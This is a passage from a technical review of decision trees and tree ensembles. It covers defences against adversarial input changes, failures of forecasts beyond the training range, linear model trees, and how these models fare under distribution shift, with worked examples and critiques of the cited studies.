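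The ratio also does not reflect any loss of accuracy, because it covers only inputs the model classifies correctly. At r = 0.3, examples of different classes must differ by at least 0.6 on some feature, more than half its range. If the classes overlap heavily, pruning can delete most of the smaller one, and a model that nearly always predicts the larger class is very robust but of little use.

### Scoring a split by its worst case

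Changing how the training algorithm chooses splits can also make trees more robust. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with ten training points. A split on one feature classifies eight of them correctly, but all ten lie within ε of the threshold. An attacker who can change each feature by ε can move all eight correctly classified points to the wrong side, so the worst-case accuracy is 0. A split on another feature classifies only seven points correctly, but no point is within ε of the threshold, so the worst-case accuracy is still 70%. Robust training picks the second split, whereas ordinary training would pick the first because it classifies more of the unperturbed points correctly.

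In general, let S(j, η, I) be the usual score for splitting the examples I on feature j at threshold η. The robust score is the lowest value that an attacker can cause,

$$RS(j,\eta,I)=\min_{I'}\,S(j,\eta,I'),$$

where I′ is any version of the examples with each feature changed by at most ε. The algorithm chooses the split with the highest robust score.

Only examples within ε of the threshold can change sides, but m such examples can be arranged in $2^m$ ways, and finding the worst arrangement is NP-hard in general. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues check four arrangements: no examples move, all those near the threshold go left, all go right, or all swap sides. They use the lowest of the four scores.

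This shortcut can miss the worst case. Suppose four examples of class 0 are far enough to the left of the threshold that a small change can't move them across it, and four of class 1 are equally safe on the right. Each side also has one example of each class close enough to cross. All four arrangements the shortcut checks leave ten of the twelve examples correctly classified. But if both of the movable class 1 examples end up on the left and both of the movable class 0 examples on the right, only eight are correct.

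The method therefore guarantees no radius for any input, and even an exact score would cover only the training examples, one split at a time. The method adds little to the training time of boosted trees. The table gives exact average L∞ radii before and after robust training, with features scaled between 0 and 1.

| Data | Radius, ordinary | Radius, robust | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
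|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.201 | 0.406 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| Diabetes | 0.047 | 0.114 | 77.3% | 78.6% |
| RNA sequences | 0.034 | 0.054 | 96.5% | 88.0% |
| Competition data (ijcnn1) | 0.031 | 0.037 | 98.0% | 95.9% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.064 | 0.315 | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Robustness improved most on the digits, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the RNA data, the error rate more than tripled for a gain of 0.02 in radius. Some of the robust models also needed deeper trees. On all ten digits, accuracy stayed at 98% while the average size of the changes that fooled the model rose from 0.072 to 0.373. These averages come from an approximate search. The exact average for ordinary boosted trees on that task, given earlier, was 0.011, so the search can overstate radii several times.

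In tests by Yang and colleagues, robust splitting raised the median radius of single trees by a factor of 2.33, about as much as pruning did. For forests, the factor was only 1.12.

### Training on attacks, and planning for them

Kantchelian and colleagues had earlier tried adversarial boosting. Before adding each new tree, the program attacks the current model and adds the altered inputs, correctly labelled, to the training data. This helped against attacks that change few features but made the model easier to fool under the other three measures. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that boosting never revises the early trees, so their weaknesses remain in the sum, and only the later trees learn from the attacks found later. Robust splitting, by contrast, applies to every tree from the start. Adversarial boosting provides no guarantee against any kind of change.

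Treant, a method for training single trees and forests, takes the attacker into account in the loss itself. For a candidate split, let L and R be the examples that are certain to go left and right, and U those that the attacker can send either way. Treant chooses the predictions a and b of the two leaves to minimise

$$\sum_{i\in L}\ell(a,y_i)+\sum_{i\in R}\ell(b,y_i)+\sum_{i\in U}\max\{\ell(a,y_i),\ \ell(b,y_i)\},$$

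so every movable example counts at the worse of its two possible losses. In the twelve-example case above, with squared error, ordinary training predicts 1/6 on the left and 5/6 on the right, for a worst-case loss of 3. Treant predicts 1/3 and 2/3, which lowers it to 2.67. The maximum usually rules out a simple formula for a and b, so the program must search for them at every candidate split, which makes training slow. As with robust splitting, the loss concerns the training examples and certifies nothing about a new input.

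Feature partitioning does give a guarantee against attackers who completely rewrite a few features. It divides the features into non-overlapping groups and trains each tree on a different group, so changing one feature can change at most one vote. If 12 of 15 trees classify a payment as fraudulent, an attacker must change at least five votes to flip the decision, so no change to four features is enough, however large it is. But a small change to every feature can still affect all the trees at once, as in the earlier example of the lender with three trees. Partitioning also reduces accuracy, because no tree can learn a pattern that involves features from different groups, and it requires at least as many features as trees.

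### Exact certificates for boosted stumps

A certificate is a proof that no change of a given kind and size can flip the decision at a particular input. Computing one takes little computation for boosted stumps (trees with one split), because the worst L∞ change can be found one feature at a time. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019) use this to train stumps for certified robustness.

If $g_j$ is the sum of all the stumps on feature j, the lowest score within ε is

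$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}F(x+\delta)=\sum_{j}\ \min_{|\delta_j|\le\varepsilon}g_j(x_j+\delta_j).$$

Suppose a lender approves an applicant whose total score is positive. The table shows what three features contribute.

| Feature | At the recorded input | Lowest within 0.05 | Lowest within 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
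| Total | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.5 |

No change of up to 0.05 per feature can turn this approval into a refusal, but some changes of up to 0.10 can. Both statements are exact. During training, the program minimises the loss at each example's worst total instead of its recorded total. For deeper trees, it uses the looser sum bound described earlier, which may fail to certify some robust inputs.

A certificate for L∞ changes of up to 0.05 does not cover a change of 0.5 to a single field. Stumps also cannot represent combinations of features, as the three-point example in the discussion of boosting showed. Representing them requires deeper trees, which have weaker certificates.

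Certificates for a set of test inputs also do not show whether slightly different inputs would have been robust. Resilience, a stricter property, requires the decision to be robust at the test input and at every neighbouring input that could have occurred instead. If the neighbours lie within distance s of the test input and the attacker can move an input by up to r in the same metric, a certificate of radius r + s at the test input is enough to establish resilience, because every attacked neighbour lies within that radius.

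### What robust training costs

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared eight training methods on six datasets. For each dataset, they set the size of the input changes so that an ordinary forest would be fooled on about 10% of the inputs it classified correctly. They tuned every method for both accuracy and adversarial accuracy, repeated the experiment seven times, and verified the models with Kantchelian's integer program.

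The table gives medians for seven of the methods on a small radar dataset and on 10,000 card payments. "Groot" is a splitting rule that finds the worst case for each candidate threshold exactly and in constant time. The last row shows Andriushchenko and Hein's method.

| Method | Radar: adversarial accuracy | Radar: training time | Payments: adversarial accuracy | Payments: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
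| Ordinary forest | 0.83 | 0.15 s | 0.10 | 0.3 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.80 | 0.19 s | 0.03 | 2.2 s |
| Forest, robust splitting | 0.88 | 0.28 s | 0.73 | 2.2 s |
| Forest, Groot | 0.92 | 0.53 s | 0.76 | 2.5 s |
| Boosted trees, robust splitting | 0.80 | 0.29 s | 0.41 | 3.1 s |
| Forest, Treant | 0.88 | 48 min | did not finish | – |
| Certified boosted stumps | 0.90 | 36 s | 0.78 | 47 min |

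Robustness reduced ordinary accuracy only slightly here. On the payments data, every method classified 74–78% of cases correctly, and the certified stumps were the most accurate. The stumps also had the highest adversarial accuracy, but the Groot forest came within two percentage points of it in about a thousandth of the training time. Treant exceeded the 48-hour limit for tuning, training and verification on the three larger datasets.

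Gerlach and colleagues found that boosted trees with robust splitting did much worse than Chen and colleagues' results would suggest, and they are unsure why. One difference is that Gerlach and colleagues had tuned the ordinary models for robustness too. On three datasets, an ordinary forest tuned this way came within two points of the best method.

The payments figures need some caution. The permitted change of 0.00015 was chosen to overturn about a tenth of a forest's correct decisions, but it overturned 87% of them in the main comparison. Gerlach and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. They also warn that a model can raise its adversarial accuracy by mostly predicting the larger class.

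The forests with robust splitting or Groot took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, while verifying the certified stumps took about a tenth of the time needed to train them. Verification time grew steeply with the depth and number of trees. On the larger datasets, deeper ordinary forests were easier to fool, but adding trees had little effect on robustness.

### Retraining against a single attack

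Rajhans and Khawarev tested a cheaper defence in 2026 on classifiers for phishing addresses and network intrusions. They measured it with a robustness index, which is the model's accuracy under attack, averaged over all permitted sizes of change from zero to $\varepsilon_{\max}$:

$$RI=\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\mathrm{Acc}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

The average accuracies quoted earlier for ZOO and Square Attack are values of this index, with $\varepsilon_{\max}$ at 0.3 standard deviations per feature. A model can have an index of 0.5 because its accuracy falls steadily from 1 to 0 over this range, or because its accuracy is 1 up to 0.15 standard deviations and 0 beyond that. The index therefore does not determine a model's accuracy at any particular size of change.

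They altered training examples with Square Attack, the random search described earlier, at the full 0.3. They added enough of these examples to enlarge the training set by a quarter and then retrained the model. On the phishing data, XGBoost's index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.001. On the intrusion data, XGBoost's index rose by 0.075 and a random forest's rose from 0.184 to 0.340, but the forest still classified only 7% of cases correctly at the largest permitted change.

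The phishing forest got worse, falling from 0.769 to 0.720. Rajhans and Khawarev think the altered examples were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust, and suggest tuning the size of the alterations. They do not report how much the retraining results vary between random seeds, so a difference this small may not be reliable.

Retraining may make a model more robust to one attack but leave it vulnerable to others. There is some evidence that the improvement carries over. On the intrusion data, XGBoost's index also rose by 0.045 under ZOO and by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, which uses only the predicted classes. But on the phishing data, its index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928 after retraining.

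Square Attack made only 150 queries per input, so the accuracy measured under it is an upper limit on the true adversarial accuracy. The earlier comparison of ZOO with Square Attack showed that such a limit can be far too high, and this was not limited to the phishing data. On each of four datasets, the gap between the two attacks on XGBoost, averaged over five random seeds, was above 0.5. Certifying the retrained model would require an exact search or a proven lower bound at each input, and Rajhans and Khawarev computed neither.

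## What happens when the target itself leaves the training range?

Robustness to small input changes does not help a regression model when the quantity it predicts rises above the range in its training data. If a shop sold at most 100 items a day in the training data and later sells 150 in a day, a predictor that does not extrapolate cannot return 150 for any input. Its prediction intervals also stay at the old level.

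### The smallest possible error

Let A be the true value, c the largest value the model can return, and g = A/c the gap between them. If A is positive and the prediction $\hat A$ is at most c, the relative error satisfies

$$\frac{A-\hat A}{A}\;\ge\;1-\frac{c}{A}\;=\;1-\frac1g .$$

A gap of 1.15 means an error of at least 13% of the true value, a gap of 2 means at least 50%, and a gap of 8 means at least 87.5%. In the y = 2x example, the target at x = 20 is 40, but the tree's highest output is 20, so its error is at least 50%. The forest's highest output is about 19, so its error is at least about 52.5%.

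Relative errors close to 100% are easy to misread. When a forecast is too low, an error of 99% means it is a hundredth of the true value, and an error of 99.8% means it is a five-hundredth. When the true value is below the training range, the relative error can exceed 100%. If the model cannot return less than 10 and the true value is 1, the prediction is at least ten times the true value, an error of at least 900%.

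### Forecasting a total with a model trained on its parts

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, measured how much this hurts business forecasts. They work for Field Nation, an online marketplace where companies hire technicians. Their model is "global", meaning that one set of boosted trees learns from the monthly spending of all 5,658 buyers. Its inputs include each buyer's spending in earlier months. They then gave the model the spending history of the whole marketplace and had it forecast the marketplace total.

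That total was about eight times the largest training series and more than a thousand times the median buyer's spending. The model forecast between a thirtieth and a fiftieth of the true total. Islam and Mohammed found the same failure in four other datasets, three of them public. On M5, a forecasting competition dataset with sales for 30,490 product-shop combinations, the forecast was 496 times too low. The other datasets cover visitor nights in Australia, the customers of a British online wholesaler, and 300 simulated buyers.

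The table compares the measured error with the floor 1 − 1/g, with c set to the largest training series. Every input in these tests was a real past value.

| Data | Total / largest series | Floor | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | about 8 | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Simulated buyers | 11.5 | 91.3% | 93.2% |
| M5 sales | 113 | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| Australian tourism | about 8 | 87.5% | 96.1% |
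| Online wholesaler | not reported | – | 98.7% |

The floor is exact for a single tree or a forest, but boosted trees can in principle exceed the training range. Islam and Mohammed tested this by simulating buyers with gaps between about 1 and 10 and fitting 48 boosted models. None predicted more than 95% of its largest training target. The earlier three-point example overshot because its training data had no case in which both features were high. In the simulations, a large buyer's spending is high in every recent month, so the training data include cases with all the main inputs high together. This is probably why the corrections did not add up to an overshoot.

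The failure occurs only when one model forecasts both the parts and the total from unscaled data, which is unusual. Most forecasters avoid it by adding up the forecasts for the parts, as the leading M5 entrants did, or by fitting a separate model to the total. Field Nation uses other methods for the marketplace total. But the same floor applies to any single series that grows past every value in the training data.

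### Why a gap of 1.15 cost a third of the total

In the simulated data, the error was 34% at a gap of only 1.15, although the formula's minimum is 13%. The formula uses the largest training target, whereas a tree returns leaf averages, which are lower. The forecast was 66% of the total, or 0.66 × 1.15 = 0.76 times the largest training target. At a gap of 2, the error was 59%, so the forecast was about 0.82 times the largest target.

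In the y = 2x example, a minimum of five examples per leaf lowered the tree's highest output from 20 to 16. A target of 23 is only 1.15 times the largest training target, but the tree's error on it is at least 1 − 16/23 = 30%. The difference between 16 and 20 matters less as the gap grows, and the measured errors did approach the floor. The simulations did not include gaps well below 1 for comparison, so some of the 34% may also be ordinary forecasting error.

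On M5, the model's highest forecast for the total fell further below the largest target. When Islam and Mohammed trained the trees to minimise squared error, that forecast was about two-fifths of the largest training target. With absolute error it was about a quarter, because leaves then hold values close to the median, and most products sell nothing in many months. Intermediate totals followed the same pattern. For one department's sales in one shop, the floor was 24% and the error was 62%.

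### More data and bigger trees did not help

Islam and Mohammed tried the usual ways to improve a forecast. They lengthened the training period to as much as ten years, added more features, told the model which series it was forecasting, and grew up to 3,000 trees with as many as 255 leaves each. The error stayed above 90% every time. It was also above 90% when they trained only on the largest tenth of the series, because even these were far smaller than the total.

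Adding totals to the training data cut the error on the tourism data from 96% to 14%. On M5 the error fell only to 69%. The tourism data have 304 individual series and 251 totals of various kinds, while M5 has 30,490 individual series and 114 totals. The grand total of M5 therefore had almost no influence on the fit, even though it put values of the right size into the training range.

Models that can extrapolate may fail too. Islam and Mohammed trained DeepAR, a neural forecasting network, on the simulated buyers. DeepAR normally divides each series by its mean, and with that step its error was between 4% and 9%. Without it, DeepAR forecast a total close to zero, an error of 100%. The network could output values outside the training range, but it had learned no useful rule for inputs of that size.

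### A failure with a different cause

*Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports what looks like another case of the same problem. The study trains models to choose alarm settings for cells, the units of radio coverage in a phone network. These settings include how many minutes a cell may be inactive before an alarm sounds and the length of the period to check, from two to eight hours. The training data cover seven days, and the test data cover three later days.

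The study scores the models with R², which compares a model's squared error with the variance of the test targets:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the test targets}} .$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the mean of the test targets scores 0. XGBoost scored 0.89 on two other settings, but −12.46 on the length of the period and −113.44 on the inactive time. The best neural networks scored 0.96 on the length of the period and 0.85 on the inactive time. The study attributes XGBoost's negative scores to trees' inability to extrapolate on the busiest test day, when a feature measuring inactivity reached 15.3, about twice its training maximum of 7.5.

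R² can be very negative even when every prediction and target stays within its range. The period to check always lies between two and eight hours, so a model that stays within those limits is wrong by at most six hours. The published errors imply that the test targets had a standard deviation of only 0.69 hours, so a model that was always six hours off would have an R² of 1 − 36/0.48, or about −74.

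In this setting, the busy day could still explain the errors. The mean absolute error was 1.20 hours and the root mean squared error was 2.55 hours. Both figures would result if 22% of the rows had errors of 5.4 hours and the rest had none, and one day in three could contain that many rows.

The same calculation contradicts the explanation for inactive time, where the mean absolute error was 143.35 minutes and the root mean squared error was 143.98 minutes. The two can be this close only if nearly all the errors are about the same size. The absolute errors had a standard deviation of about 13 minutes, so by Chebyshev's inequality at least 98% of the test rows were wrong by more than 43 minutes. One bad day could not cause that unless it supplied nearly all the rows.

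A ceiling on predictions also fails to explain the direction of the errors. It would make the limits too low, but the study describes XGBoost's limits as severely inflated. The errors vary about as much as the targets do, as they would if the model predicted roughly 150 minutes for every row. A mistake in preparing the data or an unstable fit could cause this, but the cause cannot be determined from the published figures.

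The study concludes that neural networks are safer than trees on exceptional days. Its results for inactive time do not support this, because XGBoost must have failed on ordinary days too. The comparison also uses only ten days of data and one random seed, and no model was tuned.

### Dividing each series by its own size

The simplest fix for the marketplace model is per-series scaling, which was standard practice before Islam and Mohammed's study. It divides each series by one plus its mean before training, then multiplies the forecasts by the same amount. A total of 1,200 in a series with a mean of 1,000 and a buyer's spending of 12 in a series with a mean of 10 both become numbers close to 1.

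Scaling replaces the fixed ceiling with one that depends on the series' mean. If S is the largest scaled target in training, a forest cannot forecast more than (1 + m)S for a series with mean m. This ceiling can be very loose. If a buyer in the training data spends in only one of 60 months, the scaled target for that month is nearly 60, so the ceiling for the total would be about 60 times its mean. The ceiling also depends on the recorded history, so entering all of a series' past values ten times too high raises its ceiling about tenfold.

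Islam and Mohammed compared scaling with two alternatives. The first adds the total to the training data and gives it as much weight as all the individual series combined. The second, seasonal differencing, predicts the change from the same month a year earlier and adds it to that month's value:

$$\hat y_{t}=y_{t-12}+\hat d_{t},\qquad d_t=y_t-y_{t-12} .$$

The table gives the average error over five runs. "One step" means every input was a real past value, and "rolled" means each forecast became an input for the next month.

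| Data | Scaling: one step | Scaling: rolled | Total added: one step | Total added: rolled | Differencing: one step | Differencing: rolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace | 5.4% | 8.2% | 15.1% | 27.1% | 11.0% | 10.9% |
| Simulated buyers | 11.7% | 17.2% | 14.9% | 61.4% | 6.9% | 6.6% |
| M5 sales | 8.2% | 17.9% | 14.7% | 33.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Australian tourism | 9.6% | 10.4% | 14.0% | 15.0% | 4.6% | 4.5% |

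Adding the total raises the ceiling on the forecasts only to about the largest total so far, and a growing total soon exceeds it. When the forecasts are rolled forward, each forecast that is too low also becomes an input to the next. Scaling degrades more slowly because its ceiling is usually well above the series' recent values.

### Predicting the change instead of the level

Differencing against the value from a year earlier loses little accuracy when the forecasts are rolled forward. For the first twelve months, that earlier value is a real observation, so a bad forecast for March does not change the starting point for April.

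Seasonal differences depend on the scale of the series. Islam and Mohammed say they are scale-free, because a marketplace and a single buyer that both grow by 8% a year have the same target, but that is true of a ratio, not a difference. If the marketplace total is 1,000,000, growth of 8% is a change of 80,000, while for a buyer who spends 1,000 it is a change of 80. A model trained on buyers whose changes never exceeded 5,000 still could not predict a larger change.

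The method still works because last year's value makes up most of the forecast. With the change capped at 5,000, the forecast is 1,005,000 when the true total is 1,080,000, an error of 6.9%. Repeating last year's value would give an error of 7.4%. The trees may therefore contribute little to the forecast of the total. This would fit Islam and Mohammed's observations that the errors barely differed between runs and that the repaired models were about as accurate as a forecast that repeats the previous year.

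Predicting the ratio $y_t/y_{t-12}$ would remove the scale completely, but it caused a worse problem. When Islam and Mohammed rolled these forecasts forward, the error on the marketplace data kept growing. The ratio can be enormous when last year's value was close to zero. If a buyer's spending rises from 1 to 10,000, the training target is 10,000, and multiplying a large total by even a small fraction of that produces an absurd forecast.

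Differencing also removes the fixed ceiling on the level. If the largest yearly change in the training data is D, the forecast after k years can be as high as the last observed value plus kD. The forecast can therefore rise in a straight line forever, which is right only if past changes continue.

### Linear formulas in the leaves

A model tree, or linear model tree, fits a linear regression in each leaf instead of storing the mean. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* applies this to an ensemble whose thresholds are partly random, so that its predictions continue the trend of the regions with the most data. Islam and Mohammed also list Malistov and Trushin's 2019 method, which extrapolates linearly from the leaves of boosted trees.

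The slope in an outer leaf can depend on very few examples. Suppose the last leaf in the y = 2x data holds only x = 9 and x = 10, and a recording error changes the last target from 20 to 21. The slope rises from 2 to 3, and the prediction at x = 20 rises from 40 to 51. If the error changes the target to 17 instead, the slope is −1 and the prediction is 7. With constant leaves, the prediction would change by only half the recording error.

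LightGBM, the boosting program that Islam and Mohammed used most, has an option for linear leaves. When they trained with absolute error as the loss, this option did not help forecast the total, and the forecast error was 99.9% in every run. With squared error as the loss, the forecast error ranged from 26% to 70% over three random seeds. They also tried five strengths of a penalty on the slopes. The best setting averaged 38% error, but individual runs ranged from 12% to 70%.

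Linear leaves can cause large errors even when new inputs come from the same population as the training data. Loh, Chen and Zheng (2007), in *Extrapolation Errors in Linear Model Trees*, point out that an input can lie well inside the training data as a whole but outside the examples in its own leaf. They fitted a tree with curves in its leaves to professors' salaries at 694 American colleges. In one leaf, two colleges with unusually many applications made the curve bend steeply upward. In another, two large public universities with modest salaries pulled the curve down. These records were correct, so deleting them would not have been a proper fix.

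Loh and colleagues tested four ways to limit such errors:

- limit the prediction to the range of targets in the leaf
- allow it to leave that range by a tenth of the range's width
- limit it to the range of targets in the whole training set
- move an input that lies outside the leaf's examples to the edge of the smallest box around them, then use the formula there

The first three have no effect when a curve's predictions are wrong but still within the permitted range, as happened in the leaf with the public universities. The fourth handles this case by keeping the prediction constant beyond the leaf's examples.

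On 52 real datasets, these limits seldom increased the average squared error, and when they did, the increase was only one or two percent. They helped most when the leaves contained cubic curves or regressions on all the features. *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) also treats large extrapolation errors as a common problem with linear leaves, and limits the model's predictions in two ways.

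Even with limits on their predictions, most trees with linear leaves had lower average errors than single trees with constant leaves, which did worst of the 15 methods that Loh and colleagues compared. The test data came from the same source as the training data. For that setting, they also proved that if the true relation is linear, the harm from limiting the predictions vanishes as the training set grows, because fewer new inputs fall outside its range.

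The proof does not apply when the inputs or targets move to a new range. In the y = 2x example, limiting the linear formula's predictions to the range of training targets caps them at 20, so the formula predicts 20 at x = 20, as constant leaves do. Without that limit, the user has to trust that the slope still holds outside the training range.

### A tree that extrapolates in another sense

In *Extrapolated Random Tree for Regression*, Cai, Ma and colleagues (2023) use extrapolation to reduce the error that a leaf makes by averaging over a whole box. For a new input x, they shrink the box around x by several factors r and average the targets inside each smaller box. They then fit a curve to these averages as a function of r and take its value at r = 0, where the box would contain only x. Despite its name, the method does not solve the problem of targets that leave the training range.

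Suppose the average is 8 in the full box and 10 in a box half as wide. A straight line through the two points gives 12 at r = 0, which is a guess about the target at x itself. This guess needs training examples close to x. At x = 1,000 in the y = 2x data, the smaller boxes contain no examples, so they have no averages. Cai and colleagues assume throughout that all inputs lie in a fixed unit cube.

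Inside the data, the method had a lower error than an ordinary decision tree on 11 of 13 real datasets. But even there, its predictions can fall outside the range of the training targets. The 12 in the example equals 2 × 10 − 8, so the full box has a weight of −1, and the largest training target might be only 10.

### When extrapolation is justified

Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, review methods for predicting beyond the data. They start from the premise that any guarantee about a region without data needs an assumption about how that region relates to the observed one. The repairs above rely on unstated assumptions of this kind, but the methods in the review make theirs explicit, so a user can judge whether they are plausible.

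One approach, by Pfister and Bühlmann, assumes that the average target changes no faster outside the data than inside. In its simplest form, if the slope inside the data always lies between m and M, and the data end at b, then for any x above b

$$f(b)+m(x-b)\;\le\;f(x)\;\le\;f(b)+M(x-b) .$$

Suppose the average target is 20 at x = 10 and the slope inside the data ranges from 1.5 to 2.5. If the slope stays in that range outside the data, the true average at x = 20 lies between 35 and 45, so the forest's prediction of 19 must be wrong. The interval widens with distance, from 10 units at x = 20 to 990 units at x = 1,000. If the slope inside the data sometimes falls to zero, the interval at x = 20 becomes 20 to 45, and a constant prediction of 20 is the most cautious answer the assumption allows. The method can also limit higher derivatives, such as the curvature, instead of the slope.

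Engression, the method that Shen and Meinshausen tested on a cubic curve, relies on noise that shifts the input before f is applied. It assumes Y = f(X + ε), whereas the usual model, Y = f(X) + ε, adds the noise ε to the result. Because of this shift, training examples at the edge of the data contain information about f a little beyond the edge.

For example, let f(x) = x², with training inputs from 5 to 10 and noise between −2 and 2. If the noise shifts the input, the targets at x = 10 range from 8² = 64 to 12² = 144, and the highest gives the value of f at 12. If the noise is added to the result, the targets at x = 10 range from 98 to 102 and contain no information about f beyond 10. Shen and Meinshausen proved that, with one input feature, their assumption can be enough to determine f outside the training support. The method has no such guarantee if the noise acts on the result.

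A third approach, by Buriticá and Engelke, uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies unusually large values. It rescales the input and the target so that both follow the same standard distribution. In many models, the median of the rescaled target is then nearly linear at large inputs. Buriticá and Engelke prove a bound on the relative error that holds up to a distance beyond the data that depends on the number of training examples.

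For a bounded target, Engelke and colleagues describe a condition under which the best prediction far from the data depends only on the input's direction, not its distance from the origin. This case suits a forest best, since its predictions also stop changing with distance. But an ordinary forest can miss differences in direction. If its training features never exceed 100, the inputs (1,000, 200) and (1,000, 900) fall into the same leaf of every tree and get the same prediction.

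Dividing each input by its length turns these two into about (0.98, 0.20) and (0.74, 0.67), which a forest can tell apart. A forest trained on the directions of only the largest training inputs would still make predictions within the range of the training targets. It would be wrong wherever the target keeps changing with distance, and checking for that requires examples farther out than the training data.

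## Do tree ensembles lose less accuracy than other models when the data shift?

In classification, the output bound gives trees no advantage over other models. Trees could still benefit from making constant predictions beyond the last threshold, depending on what has changed in the data.

### When a constant prediction helps

Suppose an insurer trains its models on customers aged 20 to 60, whose renewal rate falls steadily from 90% at age 20 to 60% at age 60. The insurer then expands to a town with many 80-year-olds. A straight line fitted to the renewal rate reaches 45% at age 80, so it predicts that these customers will leave. A tree with small leaves stays at about 60% and predicts that they will renew.

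If the renewal share levels off at 60%, the tree predicts correctly for 60% of the 80-year-olds and the line for 40%. If the share continues to fall to 45%, the tree predicts correctly for 45% and the line for 55%. Both cases are covariate shifts, because age and renewal are related in the same way in both towns. The tree's constant prediction helps only if the true relation flattens or reverses outside the range of the training data. If the new town just has more 50-year-olds, neither model has to predict outside that range.

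Suppose the customers' ages stay the same, but a rival cuts its prices and the renewal share among 50-year-olds falls from 67.5% to 40%. This is a concept shift. The line and the tree both still predict renewal, so each is right about only 40% of these customers. Constant tails can't help, because every input lies within the range of the training data. Malware detectors face a similar problem when attackers rewrite their programs.

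Researchers also use the term label shift for a change in how common each class is. At least one of p(x) and p(y | x) must change as well, because together they determine the class shares. Label shift can have a large effect on accuracy. For example, if a model always predicts the same class and that class's share of cases falls from 75% to 43%, the model's accuracy falls from 75% to 43%.

A comparison of models under shift can use either the drop in accuracy or the accuracy after the shift, and the two measures can rank models differently. A model that falls from 90% to 80% loses more accuracy than one that falls from 75% to 72%, but is still more accurate after the shift.

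### Fifteen shifts between places and groups

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 binary classification tasks. In each task, they trained the models on some groups and tested them on both new cases from those groups and a held-out group. For example, a model might predict diabetes for people of a race absent from its training data, or income in a region it had not seen. They tried 100 settings for each method and chose the one that performed best on data from the training groups.

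The methods included three boosted-tree programs (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost), ordinary neural networks, networks designed for tabular data, and several kinds of robust training. One kind of robust training, distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), trains a network on the reweighting of the training examples on which it does worst. Others train a network to do equally well on several known groups, in the hope that it will do well on an unknown one.

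Across all tasks and methods, accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.81. Accuracy before the shift and the change in class shares together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after it. Much of this reflects differences between tasks, since unemployment was easy to predict and hospital readmission was hard, both before and after the shift. These figures are therefore weaker evidence about differences between models than they seem.

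No method consistently beat the boosted trees. Gardner and colleagues scored each method by dividing its accuracy after the shift by the best accuracy any method reached on the same task. CatBoost averaged 99.4%. FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, averaged 96.8%, slightly ahead of XGBoost and LightGBM at 96.4%. Several other networks matched those two or scored just below them.

The next table averages the published accuracies over the 15 tasks for the nine methods that ran on all of them. The last column leaves out HELOC, a task about repaying home loans.

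| Method | Kind | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop (points) | Drop without HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | boosted trees | 85.2% | 77.7% | 7.5 | 7.0 |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 85.0% | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| LightGBM | boosted trees | 84.3% | 75.7% | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| NODE | tree-like network | 84.8% | 75.7% | 9.1 | 7.5 |
| Plain network | network | 84.1% | 75.5% | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| ResNet | network | 84.2% | 75.2% | 8.9 | 7.3 |
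| DRO | robust training | 83.6% | 73.8% | 9.8 | 8.3 |
| TabTransformer | network | 83.2% | 73.0% | 10.2 | 8.7 |
| DRO over classes | robust training | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 9.2 |

CatBoost lost the least accuracy when the data shifted and was the most accurate afterwards. But XGBoost and LightGBM lost about as much as the plain network and ResNet. All three tree programs make constant predictions outside the range of the training data, so this property cannot explain CatBoost's lead.

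This comparison may be slightly unfair to trees. For tasks without an obvious group to hold out, Gardner and colleagues tried several groups and kept the one that caused the largest drop in accuracy for tuned XGBoost and LightGBM. That group may be less hard for networks.

### What the losses consist of

Many of the drops come from label shift alone. In HELOC, the class that was more common in training fell from 74.5% of cases to 43.1%. Eight of the 12 methods, including XGBoost, had exactly these accuracies before and after the shift, so they had almost certainly learned to predict that class for everyone. CatBoost had not, and its accuracy after the shift was 58.2%. The accuracies before the shift are imprecise because they come from only 278 test cases from the training groups.

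In predicting high lead levels in children's blood, all 12 methods were as accurate as always answering "no", which scored 97.1% before the shift and 92.0% after it. Trees and networks therefore had the same five-point drop as a rule that uses no inputs.

The largest drop occurred on ASSISTments, where the models predict whether a pupil will answer the next question correctly. Their accuracy was 93–94% at schools in the training data but only 55–59% at the new schools, where the trees did no better than the networks. Simply predicting that every pupil would answer incorrectly would have been 56% accurate at the new schools.

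Higher starting accuracy helped trees on some tasks. When predicting whether a patient would have a long stay in intensive care, the three boosted-tree programs were right in 69–71% of cases before the shift and 66–67% after it. The plain network scored 60% and 54%, so most of the trees' lead after the shift was already there before it.

Some TableShift tasks hold out a range of a numerical variable, such as body-mass index or the length of a hospital stay, so some of their test inputs may lie outside the training range. But TableShift reports accuracy for whole groups, not separately for those inputs. It also includes no random forest or nearest-neighbour model, and its boosted trees are not strictly non-extrapolating predictors.

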